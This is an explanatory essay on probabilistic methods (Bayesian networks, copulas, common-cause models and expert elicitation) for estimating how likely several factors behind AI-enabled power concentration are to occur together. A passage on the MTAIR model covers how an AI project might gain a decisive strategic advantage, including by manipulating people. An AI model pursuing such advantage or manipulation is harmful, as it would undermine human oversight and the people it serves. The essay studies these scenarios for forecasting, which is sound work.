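Each factor in a Bayesian network is a node, and an arrow runs from a parent to the child it influences. The child's table gives its probability for every combination of its parents' states. The joint probability is then the chain rule with shorter conditions:

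P(all the factors) = product of P(each factor given its parents)

The shortening is valid only if, once a factor's parents are known, the other earlier factors add no information about it, so each missing arrow is an assumption. For example, leaving out the arrow from fast takeoff to exclusive access assumes that takeoff speed affects access only through other factors in the network, such as a decisive lead.

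*Probabilistic Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (2010) recommends choosing a factor's direct causes as its parents, because the independence assumptions then hold automatically. Arrows don't have to represent causes, but they can't form a cycle.

### Three factors with a common cause

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a software intelligence explosion has a 40% chance. If it happens, a fast takeoff is 90% likely and a decisive lead is 50% likely. If it doesn't, each is 10% likely. The network has two arrows, from the explosion to the takeoff and from the explosion to the lead. Those five probabilities fully specify the network and imply the following counts in a thousand futures.

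| | Explosion | No explosion | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Fast takeoff | 360 | 60 | 420 |
| Decisive lead | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| Both | 180 | 6 | 186 |
| Chance of a lead, given a fast takeoff | 50% | 10% | 44% |
| Chance of a lead, given no fast takeoff | 50% | 10% | 13% |

Multiplying the marginal probabilities, 42% and 26%, gives 10.9%. The joint probability is 18.6%, because takeoffs and leads both occur mostly in the explosion futures.

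In the explosion column, a lead is 50% likely with or without a fast takeoff, and in the other column it is 10% likely either way. Once we know whether an explosion has happened, learning whether the takeoff was fast doesn't change the probability of a lead, so the lead and the takeoff are **conditionally independent** given the explosion.

If someone doesn't know whether there was an explosion, learning that takeoff was fast raises their probability of an explosion from 40% to 86%, which raises their probability of a lead from 26% to 44%. Inference can run backwards along one arrow, from takeoff to explosion, and then forwards along another, from explosion to lead.

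Multiplying is still correct within each column, which suggests a simple method for handling a common cause. Multiply separately for each state of the cause, then take the weighted average:

0.4 × (90% × 50%) + 0.6 × (10% × 10%) = 18.6%

The example leaves out the direct link from a fast takeoff to a decisive lead. Faster progress can widen the gap between leader and follower. Suppose that, with an explosion, a lead is 54% likely if takeoff is fast and 14% likely if it isn't, and that without an explosion the figures are 28% and 8%. The marginals are still 42% for a fast takeoff and 26% for a lead, but the joint probability rises to 21.1%. Omitting this link understates the joint probability by 2.5 percentage points. Omitting the explosion as well, and treating takeoff and lead as independent, understates it by about 10 points.

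### Two causes of the same effect

Independent causes can become negatively dependent once someone observes their shared effect. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* illustrates this with wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the grass is wet, the probability that the sprinkler was on is 43%, but learning that it rained lowers this to 19%, because the rain already accounts for the wet grass. Statisticians call this **explaining away**.

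A decisive lead could come from a software intelligence explosion or from a government merging its country's AI companies into one project. As an invented example, suppose that each has a 20% chance of happening, that the two are independent, and that a lead occurs whenever at least one happens. Of a hundred futures, 20 contain an explosion, 20 contain a merger and 4 contain both, so 36 contain a lead. Learning that there is a lead raises the probability of an explosion from 20% to 56%. Learning that there was also a merger brings it back to 20%.

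This can mislead anyone who reasons backwards from an outcome. Given a lead, the explosion and the merger are each 56% likely. Multiplying those figures gives a 31% chance that both happened, but the correct figure is 4 in 36, or 11%.

Historical evidence has the same problem. A researcher who studies only successful coups may find that plotters with strong public support tended to have weak military backing, even if the two were unrelated among everyone who considered a coup. Plotters who lacked both would mostly have failed and so would be missing from the sample.

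### How many probabilities each diagram needs

A full tree of *n* yes-or-no factors needs 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities. In a network, a factor with *k* parents needs 2ᵏ, so the number grows exponentially with the number of parents (*A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bayesian Networks with Local Structure*, 2013). The network saves work only if most factors have few parents. If every factor influences all the later ones, the network needs as many probabilities as the tree.

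| Factors | Full tree | Network, at most two parents each | Pairs of factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | up to 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 31 | up to 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,023 | up to 35 | 45 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | up to 75 | 190 |

The last column matters for methods that need a correlation for every pair, such as copulas, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists alongside Bayesian networks as a way to model dependence.

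Giving a factor more than two states also makes the tables larger. The fastest takeoffs account for much of the risk, so an estimator may want to separate slow, fast and very fast progress. The table for each factor that depends directly on takeoff speed then grows by half.

The "noisy-OR" rule simplifies a factor with many parents by giving each cause its own chance of producing the effect and assuming that the causes act independently. If one cause would produce a lead 30% of the time and another 20%, the two together do so 44% of the time, since 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. A factor with ten parents then needs ten probabilities, plus one for unlisted causes, instead of 1,024. But the rule fits some of the links described earlier poorly. Under it, two causes together never add more than the sum of their separate effects, whereas Forethought argues that exclusive access and loyal AI are especially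 dangerous in combination. The rule also can't represent a factor that makes the effect less likely, as a fast takeoff may do for automated military force at first.

A tree is better when there are only a few events, they have a natural order, and the questions change from branch to branch. It is also easier to explain to someone who has never seen either diagram. A network is better when there are many factors with few direct influences among them, or when evidence may arrive in any order and the estimator wants to update all the probabilities at once. An estimator could also combine the two, using a tree for the year of the takeoff and who controls the leading project, then drawing a small network for each branch.

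### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

An earlier project, Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), tried to do this for the whole debate about catastrophic AI risk. It expanded Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements in the field. The team built its model in Analytica, a program in which users draw nodes and arrows, attach probabilities and run simulations, and grouped related nodes into modules. An arrow means that information about one node changes the estimate for another.

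Four of the nodes in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* overlap substantially with the first three risk factors. They represent whether there will be an intelligence explosion, whether AI capability will jump suddenly for some other reason, how fast the economy will grow afterwards, and whether there will be many comparably powerful systems or only a few. The explosion node has a software path and a hardware path. The software path requires that improvements don't become much harder to find, that intelligence has no low ceiling, and that progress depends mainly on intelligence rather than on slow physical processes.

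Takeoff speed has no direct arrow to whether AI is widely distributed, because progress could accelerate equally for everyone. It affects distribution through other nodes, such as how easily followers can imitate the leader, whether the leader buys up or eliminates its rivals, and how much developers keep secret. The faster AI can improve itself, the more a developer gains by using a new idea in its own research instead of selling it, so a fast takeoff would encourage secrecy even before anyone had a decisive lead.

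Speed and distribution need separate nodes. In the team's summary of well-known positions, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but only Yudkowsky expects it to leave power in a few systems.

A later module models whether a project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which is similar to a decisive lead. Governments, laws and rival AI systems must first fail to prevent it. To pass the module's deliberately demanding test, the project must then be able to produce more than half of the world's economic output before its rivals catch up. A hypothetical project that started at 0.1% of world output and doubled its output every month, while everyone else's stayed constant, would need about ten months. The team thought a project that could manipulate people might need a much smaller advantage, since political leaders have taken over countries without first controlling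 most of the national wealth.

MTAIR's main product was a map of the arguments. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an initial software version that could accept probabilities. Filling it with experts' answers was a separate task. The team had tested a card-sorting exercise to learn how people group the concepts, but *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that the team had not yet used its new methods with outside experts. The team also wondered whether the map might be more valuable than any numbers.

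The team acknowledged gaps in the map. It mostly treated intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as one quantity, though an AI system could improve only slightly on a test and become far more useful. The map's two paths to an explosion also left out a combined one, in which software and hardware progress could sustain themselves only together.

The project later produced a working numerical model, which *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents. It has about 150 objects, but its central calculation still multiplies Carlsmith's six premises. Users can enter their own probabilities, choose among reviewers' estimates, and mix in broader considerations such as the track record of past predictions of doom. The article gives an identity that makes clear what multiplying leaves out:

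average of (x × y) = average of x × average of y + covariance of x and y

The covariance is positive when x and y tend to be high together. In the article, x and y are uncertain estimates of two premises, and the model treats them as independent, so the last term is zero. The article acknowledges that the real covariances are probably not zero. The model has the same weakness as Bates's simulation, despite being built as a diagram. The identity also applies to events if each is counted as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't. In the three-factor example, it splits the 18.6% into 10.9% from the marginals and 7.7% from the dependence.

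### Newer models

In the preface to the thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) writes that MTAIR had shown that formal models of AI risk arguments were possible, but that building them by hand was arduous. To reduce that labour, Meyer's system uses language models to extract an argument's structure and then add probabilities to make a Bayesian network. It turned Carlsmith's argument into a network in minutes instead of weeks, though Meyer describes the extraction as imperfect and the validation as preliminary. Even a perfect extraction would copy the author's omissions, so if an essay leaves out a common cause, the network probably will too.

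Other recent work mostly concerns cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents each attack scenario as a Bayesian network to show which variables depend on which. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to judge when AI makes cyber risk intolerable, and sketch how to break AI-assisted phishing into measurable variables. They focus on cybersecurity partly because it has better data than most areas of AI risk.

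These projects offer useful methods for modelling power concentration, but no probabilities that such a model could reuse. They also show how easily modellers end up assuming independence again. At a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, usually without good reason. An AI system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it evade detection. An attack model that estimates these abilities separately needs a node for the system's general capability, or it will understate the chance that every step succeeds.

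### Common failures

Two factors with no arrow between them should be independent once the states of all their parents are known. If learning that one factor had occurred would still change the estimate for the other, the network is missing an arrow or a common cause. For the five factors, common causes likely to be missing include the year of the takeoff, how concentrated AI chips are, and whether the government controls the leading project.

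A decisive lead and secrecy reinforce each other, but a Bayesian network can't contain arrows in both directions between two nodes. The usual solution is to give each factor a separate node for each year and draw these arrows only from earlier years to later ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a lead in 2028. Exclusive access in 2029 is 60% likely with a lead and 20% likely without one. A lead in 2028 has an 80% chance of lasting to 2030 under exclusive access and a 40% chance otherwise. If there is no lead in 2028, the chance of one in 2030 is 5%, regardless of access. The chance of exclusive access in 2029 is then 28%, and the chance of a lead in 2030 is 16.8%. The chance of both is 10.4%, compared with the 4.7% found by multiplying the two as if they were independent.

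Tracking the factors over time makes the network grow quickly, since five factors over ten years need fifty nodes if each factor has one node per year. The same probability tables can be reused each year if the influences between factors don't change, but they may well change as attackers and defenders adapt. Jackson and colleagues suggest two alternatives, which are static models that are updated frequently and simulations of many interacting actors.

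A Bayesian network whose tables contain precise numbers based on guesses can look more accurate than it is. For cyber risk, Jackson and colleagues propose treating each weak expert judgement as a small imaginary sample. If an expert's 30% counts as three cases out of ten, and the first two real cases are both positive, the estimate rises to five out of twelve, or 42%. There are no real cases yet of a decisive lead in AI to correct the original guess.

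More detail may not improve the estimate. A critic of detailed cyber models argued that experts would do better to estimate the overall annual risk directly. Krys, a co-author of the workshop report, replied that experts find narrower questions easier, but treated reliably combining their answers as a separate problem. Easier questions help, but small errors in many probability tables can add up, and omitting a dependence can distort the result more than any one of those errors.

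An estimator can vary each guess to see how much it affects the result. In the three-factor example, raising the chance of a lead after an explosion from 30% to 70% increases the joint probability of takeoff and lead from 11.4% to 25.8%. Raising the chance of a lead without an explosion from 5% to 20% increases it only from 18.3% to 19.2%, so further research would be much more useful on the first number. Drawing the network in more than one plausible way also helps, because a result that depends on a single doubtful arrow deserves less confidence than one that holds without it.

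## Testing unknown correlations with copulas and bounds

Someone may have a probability for each of the five factors but no firm view about which ones influence which. They can still work out how much the joint probability could change with the unknown dependence between the factors, even though they don't know enough to draw a causal network.

### Bounds that need no model

The Fréchet bounds are the widest range that the marginal probabilities allow. For *n* factors,

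max(0, sum of the probabilities − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n) ≤ smallest probability

The upper bound holds because every future containing all the factors also contains the rarest one. The lower bound comes from adding up the shares of futures that lack each factor. If each of five factors has a 90% chance, each is missing from 10% of futures. Even if no two absences coincide, only 50% of futures are missing at least one factor, so the chance of all five is at least 50%.

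If each of the five factors has a 30% chance of being present, the invented figure used earlier, the chance that all five are present can be anywhere from 0 to 30%. It can be 0 because at least one factor could be absent in every possible future. Assuming independence gives 0.24%, very close to the bottom of that range. The chance that at least one factor is present lies between 30% and 100%, and assuming independence gives 83%.

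The upper bound can settle some questions even when the range is as wide as 0 to 30%. If automated enforcement had only a 2% chance, the chance of all five could not exceed 2%, whatever the correlations between them.

Partial knowledge of how the factors are related narrows the range. If the chance of a decisive lead together with exclusive access is 12%, the chance of all five factors is at most 12%. The lower bound rises if each factor is at least as likely given the earlier ones as it is on its own. By the chain rule, the chance of all five is then at least the product of their individual probabilities, and this assumption alone gives a range of 0.24% to 30%. Most of the correlations among the five factors are probably positive, but takeoff may happen too fast for automated forces to be built in time, so that minimum isn't guaranteed.

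### Separating the marginals from the dependence

To get a single number from within the range, an analyst must assume how the factors depend on each other. A copula specifies that dependence without changing the factors' marginal distributions.

Take two quantities that vary continuously, such as the speed of takeoff and the size of the leader's advantage, and replace each value by its percentile. Every percentile is equally likely, whatever the original scale, so the percentiles contain no information about the marginals. The joint distribution of the percentiles is the copula. Sklar's theorem, from 1959, establishes that any joint distribution splits up in this way:

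P(X₁ ≤ x₁, …, Xₙ ≤ xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Each F converts a value into its percentile, and C is the copula. The theorem also works in reverse, so any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution. Someone making an estimate can therefore hold the five probabilities at 30% and try different copulas. The same approach would work for the RAND simulations of a compounding economic lead, which drew every parameter independently. The draws could be correlated without changing Sytsma's ranges.

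Haugh (2016), in *An Introduction to Copulas*, notes that the copula is unique only when the marginals are continuous. A yes-or-no factor has just one cut-off, here the top 30% of its percentiles, and many different copulas give the same probability that all five percentiles land above their cut-offs. Even perfect knowledge of the joint probabilities wouldn't determine which copula to use, so the choice is partly a matter of convenience.

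### The one-factor Gaussian copula

The most convenient choice builds the dependence out of normal distributions.

1. Give each factor a hidden score, Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ. M is a draw that all five share, and Zᵢ is the factor's own. All the draws are independent and standard normal, so each score is standard normal too, and any two scores have correlation ρ.
2. Let a factor occur when its score is above 0.524, which happens 30% of the time.
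3. Fix M. The factors are now independent, and each has probability q(M) = Φ((√ρ × M − 0.524) / √(1 − ρ)), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z.
4. The chance of all five, given M, is q(M)⁵, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − q(M))⁵. Average each over the possible values of M.

Suppose ρ is 0.5. When M is 0, each factor has a 23% chance of occurring, and all five occur together 0.06% of the time. When M is 1, the figures are 60% and 8%, and when M is 2, they are 90% and 58%. Averaged over all values of M, the probability that all five occur is 5.5%, about 23 times what it would be if the factors were independent. M exceeds 1 in only 16% of futures, but those futures account for nearly nine-tenths of the cases in which all five factors occur.

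| Correlation between scores, ρ | Chance of a second factor, given one | All five | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.24% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 1.4% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 5.5% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 13% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The average number of factors per future is 1.5 in every row because the marginal probabilities don't change. Correlation changes only how the factors are spread across futures. In this model, a higher ρ means that more futures contain all five factors and more contain none, so positive dependence of this kind raises the probability of "all" and lowers the probability of "any".

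ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, not between the events themselves. When ρ is 0.5, the ordinary correlation between two of the yes-or-no factors is only 0.32, so anyone who entered 0.32 as ρ would get too low an answer. Because few people have intuitions about hidden scores, it helps to translate ρ back into the chain rule. With ρ at 0.5, the first factor has a 30% chance, the second has a 52% chance given the first, and the remaining three have chances of 64%, 72% and 76%, each given all the factors before it. Someone who finds 76% absurdly high for automated enforcement, even given the other four factors, should reject a ρ of 0.5.

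A single ρ also gives all ten pairs the same correlation. Haugh's more general version gives each factor its own weight on M, so the correlation between two scores is the product of their weights. If automated enforcement gets a weight of zero and the other four keep their correlations of 0.5, the chance of all five falls from 5.5% to 2.2%.

Negative correlations need a different construction. Two scores can have a correlation of −1, but five can't all have a correlation below −0.25 with one another, because the variance of their sum is 5 + 20ρ and a variance can't be negative. At exactly −0.25 the scores always sum to zero, so they can't all be above 0.524, and the chance of all five factors occurring together is zero.

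### Tail dependence

Users of the Gaussian copula can easily overlook that it makes events less likely to occur together as they get rarer. The coefficient of upper tail dependence measures this. It is the limit, as a percentile u approaches 100%, of the chance that one quantity is above its u-th percentile given that another is above its own. For a Gaussian copula, the limit is zero unless the correlation is perfect. According to slides from RiskLab at ETH Zurich, which credit the result to Masaaki Sibuya, extreme events far enough into the tails occur "fairly independently", however high the correlation.

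The t copula starts from the same correlated normal scores but divides them all by one shared random number. When that number is small, all the scores become more extreme together. A parameter called the degrees of freedom controls how often this happens, and when it is very large, the t copula is practically Gaussian. The comparison below uses a correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom.

| Probability of each event | Chance of the second given the first, Gaussian | Same, t copula |
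|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52% | 53% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Approaching zero | 0% | 25% |

The choice between a Gaussian and a t copula hardly matters for factors at 30%. The chance of all five is about 6% under the t copula and 5.5% under the Gaussian. The choice matters a lot if someone models takeoff speed and the size of the lead as continuous quantities and looks at the most extreme 0.1% of each. In that range, the fastest takeoffs coincide with the largest leads only a fifth as often under a Gaussian copula as under this t copula.

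The available data are often insufficient to distinguish a Gaussian copula from a t copula. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, found that most pairs of currencies and of major stocks were compatible with a Gaussian copula, but they couldn't reject a t copula with enough degrees of freedom either. For highly correlated assets, the difference could be large, and a Gaussian copula might miss three out of five extreme events that happen together. Their tests used long price records, and there is no comparable record of AI takeoffs.

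The standard t copula makes joint extremes equally likely at the top and the bottom, though very fast progress might link the factors more strongly than very slow progress does. Demarta and McNeil (2005), in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, construct skewed and grouped versions that allow more varied dependence, but each adds parameters that someone forecasting AI would have to guess.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

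The Gaussian copula had its biggest test in finance. Banks pooled loans or bonds and sold claims on the pool, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), in slices that absorbed losses in a fixed order. Haugh gives a simplified example, taken from Donnelly and Embrechts's *The Devil Is in the Tails* (2010), in which the pool has 125 bonds. The riskiest slice absorbs the first three defaults, the middle slice the next three, and the senior slice loses money only if at least seven bonds default.

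The distinction between "any" and "all" also mattered to the value of these slices. Higher correlation lowers the expected loss on the riskiest slice, because it makes very few defaults more likely, and raises the expected loss on the senior slice, because it also makes very many defaults more likely. An investor who assumed too little correlation would therefore underestimate the senior slice's risk.

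Li (1999), in *On Default Correlation*, proposed deriving the marginal distribution of each borrower's time until default from market prices, such as those of risky bonds, and joining these distributions with a copula. The Gaussian copula became the standard model for CDOs, and people also used it for securities backed by other assets, including mortgages.

Traders could not observe the correlation as directly, so they chose the ρ that made the model's price for a slice match the market price. If the model had been right, every slice of a pool would have given the same ρ. Haugh reports that different slices gave different values, and that for some middle slices, either no value of ρ matched the price or several did. A ρ obtained this way summarizes prices and contains no independent information about how borrowers will behave in a crisis.

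An early failure came in May 2005, when rating agencies suddenly downgraded Ford and General Motors. Some investors had taken on the risk of the first losses in pools containing the two companies and hedged with an opposite position in the middle slice. The hedge relied on the perceived risk of all the borrowers moving together, which assumed too much correlation. The two companies' risk jumped while the others' barely moved, so the investors lost money on the first-loss slice and made almost nothing back on the middle one.

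The failure in 2008 was much larger. Haugh argues that the market in these securities had grown so big that it could itself deepen a fall in house prices, which no historical correlation could reflect. This was a reply to people who had defended their risk management by pointing out that American house prices had never fallen nationwide. Firms did run stress tests, but mostly by raising ρ or the price of default insurance. The model offered no clear way to work out which ρ would correspond to a nationwide housing slump, so nobody could tell whether a test was severe enough.

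Experts knew about many of these weaknesses beforehand. *Credit models and the crisis* (2009) cites warnings published in 2006 and a London conference that year whose proceedings were subtitled "Life After Copulas". Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, says users largely ignored the warnings because the formula was making them so much money. Haugh blames the people who misused the formula and failed to understand the risks, though he adds that some market participants knew well before 2008 that it was little more than a way of quoting prices. Blaming the users more than the formula seems right, since banks would have had reasons to sell these securities under almost any model. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, draw on 114 interviews with market participants to study how the models were developed and used.

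A forecaster of power concentration could easily repeat the mistake made in bank stress tests by assuming that raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.8 is a severe test. Nobody can judge how severe it is without an explanation of what would make the factors move together that much.

### Common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with backup equipment. A reactor may have several pumps so that it stays safe if one fails, but a single flood or maintenance error can disable them all. According to *Common-Cause Failures*, risk analyses of nuclear plants have considered such failures since the early 1970s, and the industry has worked continuously on models and data for them.

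The simplest of these models has one parameter, β, the share of a component's failure probability that comes from a common cause. Its central assumption, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, is that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. Suppose each of two pumps has a 1% chance of failing when needed (an invented figure). If they fail independently, both fail 0.01% of the time. If β is 10%, the common cause disables both 0.1% of the time and independent failures add a little under 0.01%, so a double failure is about eleven times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent.

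The five factors fit the same structure. If β is 40%, also an invented figure, a common cause brings about all five in 12% of futures (40% of 30%). In the other 88%, each factor occurs independently with a probability of about 20.5%, which keeps each factor's overall probability at 30%. The chance of all five is then 12.0%, nearly all of it from the common cause, and the chance of at least one is 72%.

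In this model, the chance of a second factor given one is 52%, the same as in the Gaussian copula with ρ at 0.5. The two models assign the same probability to every factor and every pair, but this one gives 12% for all five factors together and the Gaussian copula gives 5.5%. The shape of the dependence matters far more here than the choice between a Gaussian and a t copula did.

The chance of all five factors occurring can also fall outside the range these two models give. If each factor has a 30% chance and each pair a 15.7% chance, the chance of all five can be anything from 0 to 15.7%. For example, it would be zero if exactly four factors occurred in 26% of futures, exactly one in 45% and none in the rest, with each factor equally likely to be the one missing or the one present. Even careful estimates of all ten pairwise correlations therefore don't determine the joint probability.

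β has the advantage that people can debate it by asking how likely a single event is to bring all five factors. They can name candidates, such as a software intelligence explosion inside a government project that already commands automated forces. Its weakness is the assumption that one event brings all five. A software explosion in 2028 might bring a fast takeoff, a decisive lead and exclusive access long before anyone had built an automated army. If the common cause brought the first four factors for certain but automated enforcement only half the time, the chance of all five would drop from 12% to about 6%.

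Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that analyses of commercial nuclear plants now mainly use the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models, which allow for partial failures. The alpha-factor model has a separate parameter for the share of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Engineers can estimate these shares from records of real failures. For power concentration, the extra parameters would be guesses, and β may be about as much detail as the evidence supports.

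### Correlation without causes

None of these methods can supply a correlation that nobody has measured. The probabilities in the Gaussian copula table run from 0.24% to 30%, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one row over another. But an estimator can look for the row where a decision would change. If a policy is worthwhile only when the chance of all five exceeds 5%, the estimator has to judge whether ρ is above or below roughly 0.5, and judging a few conditional probabilities may be enough to settle that.

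A copula also can't predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose a decisive lead and exclusive access each have a 30% chance, with ρ at 0.5. The lead then has a 52% chance in futures with exclusive access and about a 20% chance in futures without it. A law forcing companies to share access would cut the chance of a lead from 30% to about 20% if exclusive access causes leads and the two share no other cause. If leads cause exclusive access instead, or a very fast takeoff causes both, the law leaves the chance of a lead at 30%. The copula is identical in all three cases because it describes only how often the two occur together. To compare policies, an estimator also has to specify what causes what.

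## Asking people for conditional probabilities

Bayesian networks and copulas organise probabilities, but the probabilities for the five risk factors have to come from people's judgement, or perhaps from language models. The answers depend a lot on how an estimator asks.

### The questions

An estimator should first define each factor, including the date and the actor it applies to. "Will a company keep its best AI to itself?" is too vague. It would be better to ask, "If one company has a decisive lead at the end of 2030, how likely is it that the same company has exclusive access at the end of 2032?"

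Conditions need to be worded as carefully as outcomes, because respondents draw inferences from them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked how the risk of human extinction from AI would change if no safe, human-level AI existed by 2070. Experts who were worried about AI raised their estimates by half on average, while a more sceptical group lowered theirs by a fifth. The sceptics may have inferred that such a world probably had no human-level AI at all. "Given no fast takeoff" is ambiguous in the same way, since it covers both steady progress and a stall.

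The questions can then go in this order:

1. Ask for the probability of the first factor, then for each later factor given all the earlier ones.
2. Ask about the other branch too, as in "and if no company has a decisive lead?" Metaculus uses such pairs in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series based on McCaslin and colleagues' study.
3. Ask again in reverse order, preferably on another day and without the earlier answers in view.
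4. Use Bayes' rule to work out what the first answers imply about the reversed ones: P(L given X) = P(X given L) × P(L) / P(X).
5. Ask directly for the chance that all the factors occur, and compare it with the product from the first step.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives a reason to care whether the answers agree. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects that, of 100 similar cases, 20 will have a decisive lead and 12 will have both a lead and exclusive access. Then the only forecast of exclusive access given a lead that matches what happens is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

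### Repairing an incoherent set

The first answers below contradict one another. All the numbers are invented.

| Question about one company | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive lead at the end of 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| Exclusive access at the end of 2032 | 30% | 28% |
| Exclusive access, given a lead | 70% | 60% |
| Exclusive access, given no lead | 25% | 20% |
| Lead, given exclusive access | 30% | 43% |
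| Both | 5% | 12% |

The first answers give three different values for the chance of both a lead and exclusive access. Starting from the lead, it is 20% × 70%, or 14%. Starting from exclusive access, it is 30% × 30%, or 9%. The direct answer was 5%, which is less than the 6% expected if the two were independent. That implies a lead makes exclusive access less likely, but the estimator had just said it makes it more likely. Under Bayes' rule, a 14% chance of both and a 30% chance of exclusive access imply a 47% chance of a lead given exclusive access, but the estimator answered 30%.

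To repair the set of answers, the estimator should revisit what they were thinking of when they gave each one. The 30% may have come from thinking about companies that withhold models today. Many of these companies lack a decisive lead, but they also lack exclusive access as defined here. Applying the definition strictly lowers the chance of exclusive access without a lead to 20%. The estimator also decides that rivals or courts would obtain comparable systems more often than they had assumed, which lowers the chance of exclusive access with a lead from 70% to 60%. Out of a hundred futures, 12 of the 20 with a lead now have exclusive access, as do 16 of the 80 without one. The remaining answers can be calculated from those counts.

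A program could repair incoherent answers by finding the nearest coherent set of numbers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model put 40.00% on a stock's return falling in one range, 38.33% on the next range, and 81.67% on the two combined. Moving each answer by about 1.1 percentage points makes them coherent. But this adjustment treats all three answers as equally reliable, when one may be a careful estimate and another a mistake.

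Consistent probabilities aren't necessarily accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) found that models with more consistent conditional forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9. But adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent didn't improve its accuracy. A contradiction is therefore most useful as a sign that the forecaster needs to reconsider their estimates.

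### How well people do

In a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin and colleagues spent part of 2022 and 2023 interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. They asked which events would change the interviewees' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters and eleven worried experts then judged how likely some of these events were, and how likely extinction would be if each one happened.

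At first, forecasters often gave a higher probability to an event and extinction together than to extinction alone. The joint probability cannot be higher, so the survey asked people to revise their answers whenever this happened.

Coherent answers can also have surprising implications. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections or other parts of ordinary life. The forecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1%, rising to 10% if such a lockout happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, half the forecaster's total risk. These answers imply that if AI did cause extinction, there would be a 50% chance that such a lockout had come first. Asking the forecaster for that probability directly would have tested whether they believed it.

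Seven of the superforecasters later judged all 16 combinations of four events. Their scenario probabilities had to add up to 100%, and the form displayed the overall extinction risk implied by their answers. This format rules out contradictory conditional probabilities because they are all calculated from the same set of scenario probabilities. However, the number of scenarios doubles with each added event, so five events would need 32.

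The group's average extinction risk was 0.94% in this exercise, up from 0.25% in the main survey. Two people had raised their estimates about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the remaining five hadn't changed theirs. At least seven months had passed since the survey, so AI news could have caused the changes as easily as the exercise could. Part of the increase may also come from how the average was calculated. McCaslin and colleagues averaged the scenario probabilities and the extinction probabilities separately across people before combining them, which may not give the same result as averaging each person's own total.

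Nobody knows how accurate such forecasts are. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, and the first of these questions resolve in 2030.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to find out why they disagreed. The questions that would most change each group's mind were fairly different. The worried group mostly chose questions about making AI safe, and the sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. A list of five factors may therefore suit one forecaster's way of thinking much better than another's. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing someone else's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities. If the combined estimate differs a lot from the forecaster's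 direct estimate, either the breakdown omits something or the forecaster has overlooked something it includes.

### How well language models do

Answering dozens of conditional questions tires people, but asking a language model takes little effort. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, though, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. They are also testing forecasts on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

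*Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) tested seven models on puzzles with known answers. Each model estimated an event's probability directly. In separate sessions, it estimated the probability of each possible hidden cause and the probability of the event given each cause. Potash used these to calculate a second figure for the event's probability. For the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two figures differed by less than two percentage points on average. Every model made larger errors where its two figures differed more.

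The gap between a model's direct answer and the figure built from parts doesn't show which one to trust. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's figures disagreed widely, the one built from parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but the direct answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were better on average. Asking the same question in several wordings helps when a model's answers merely fluctuate, but not when the model contradicts itself the same way each time.

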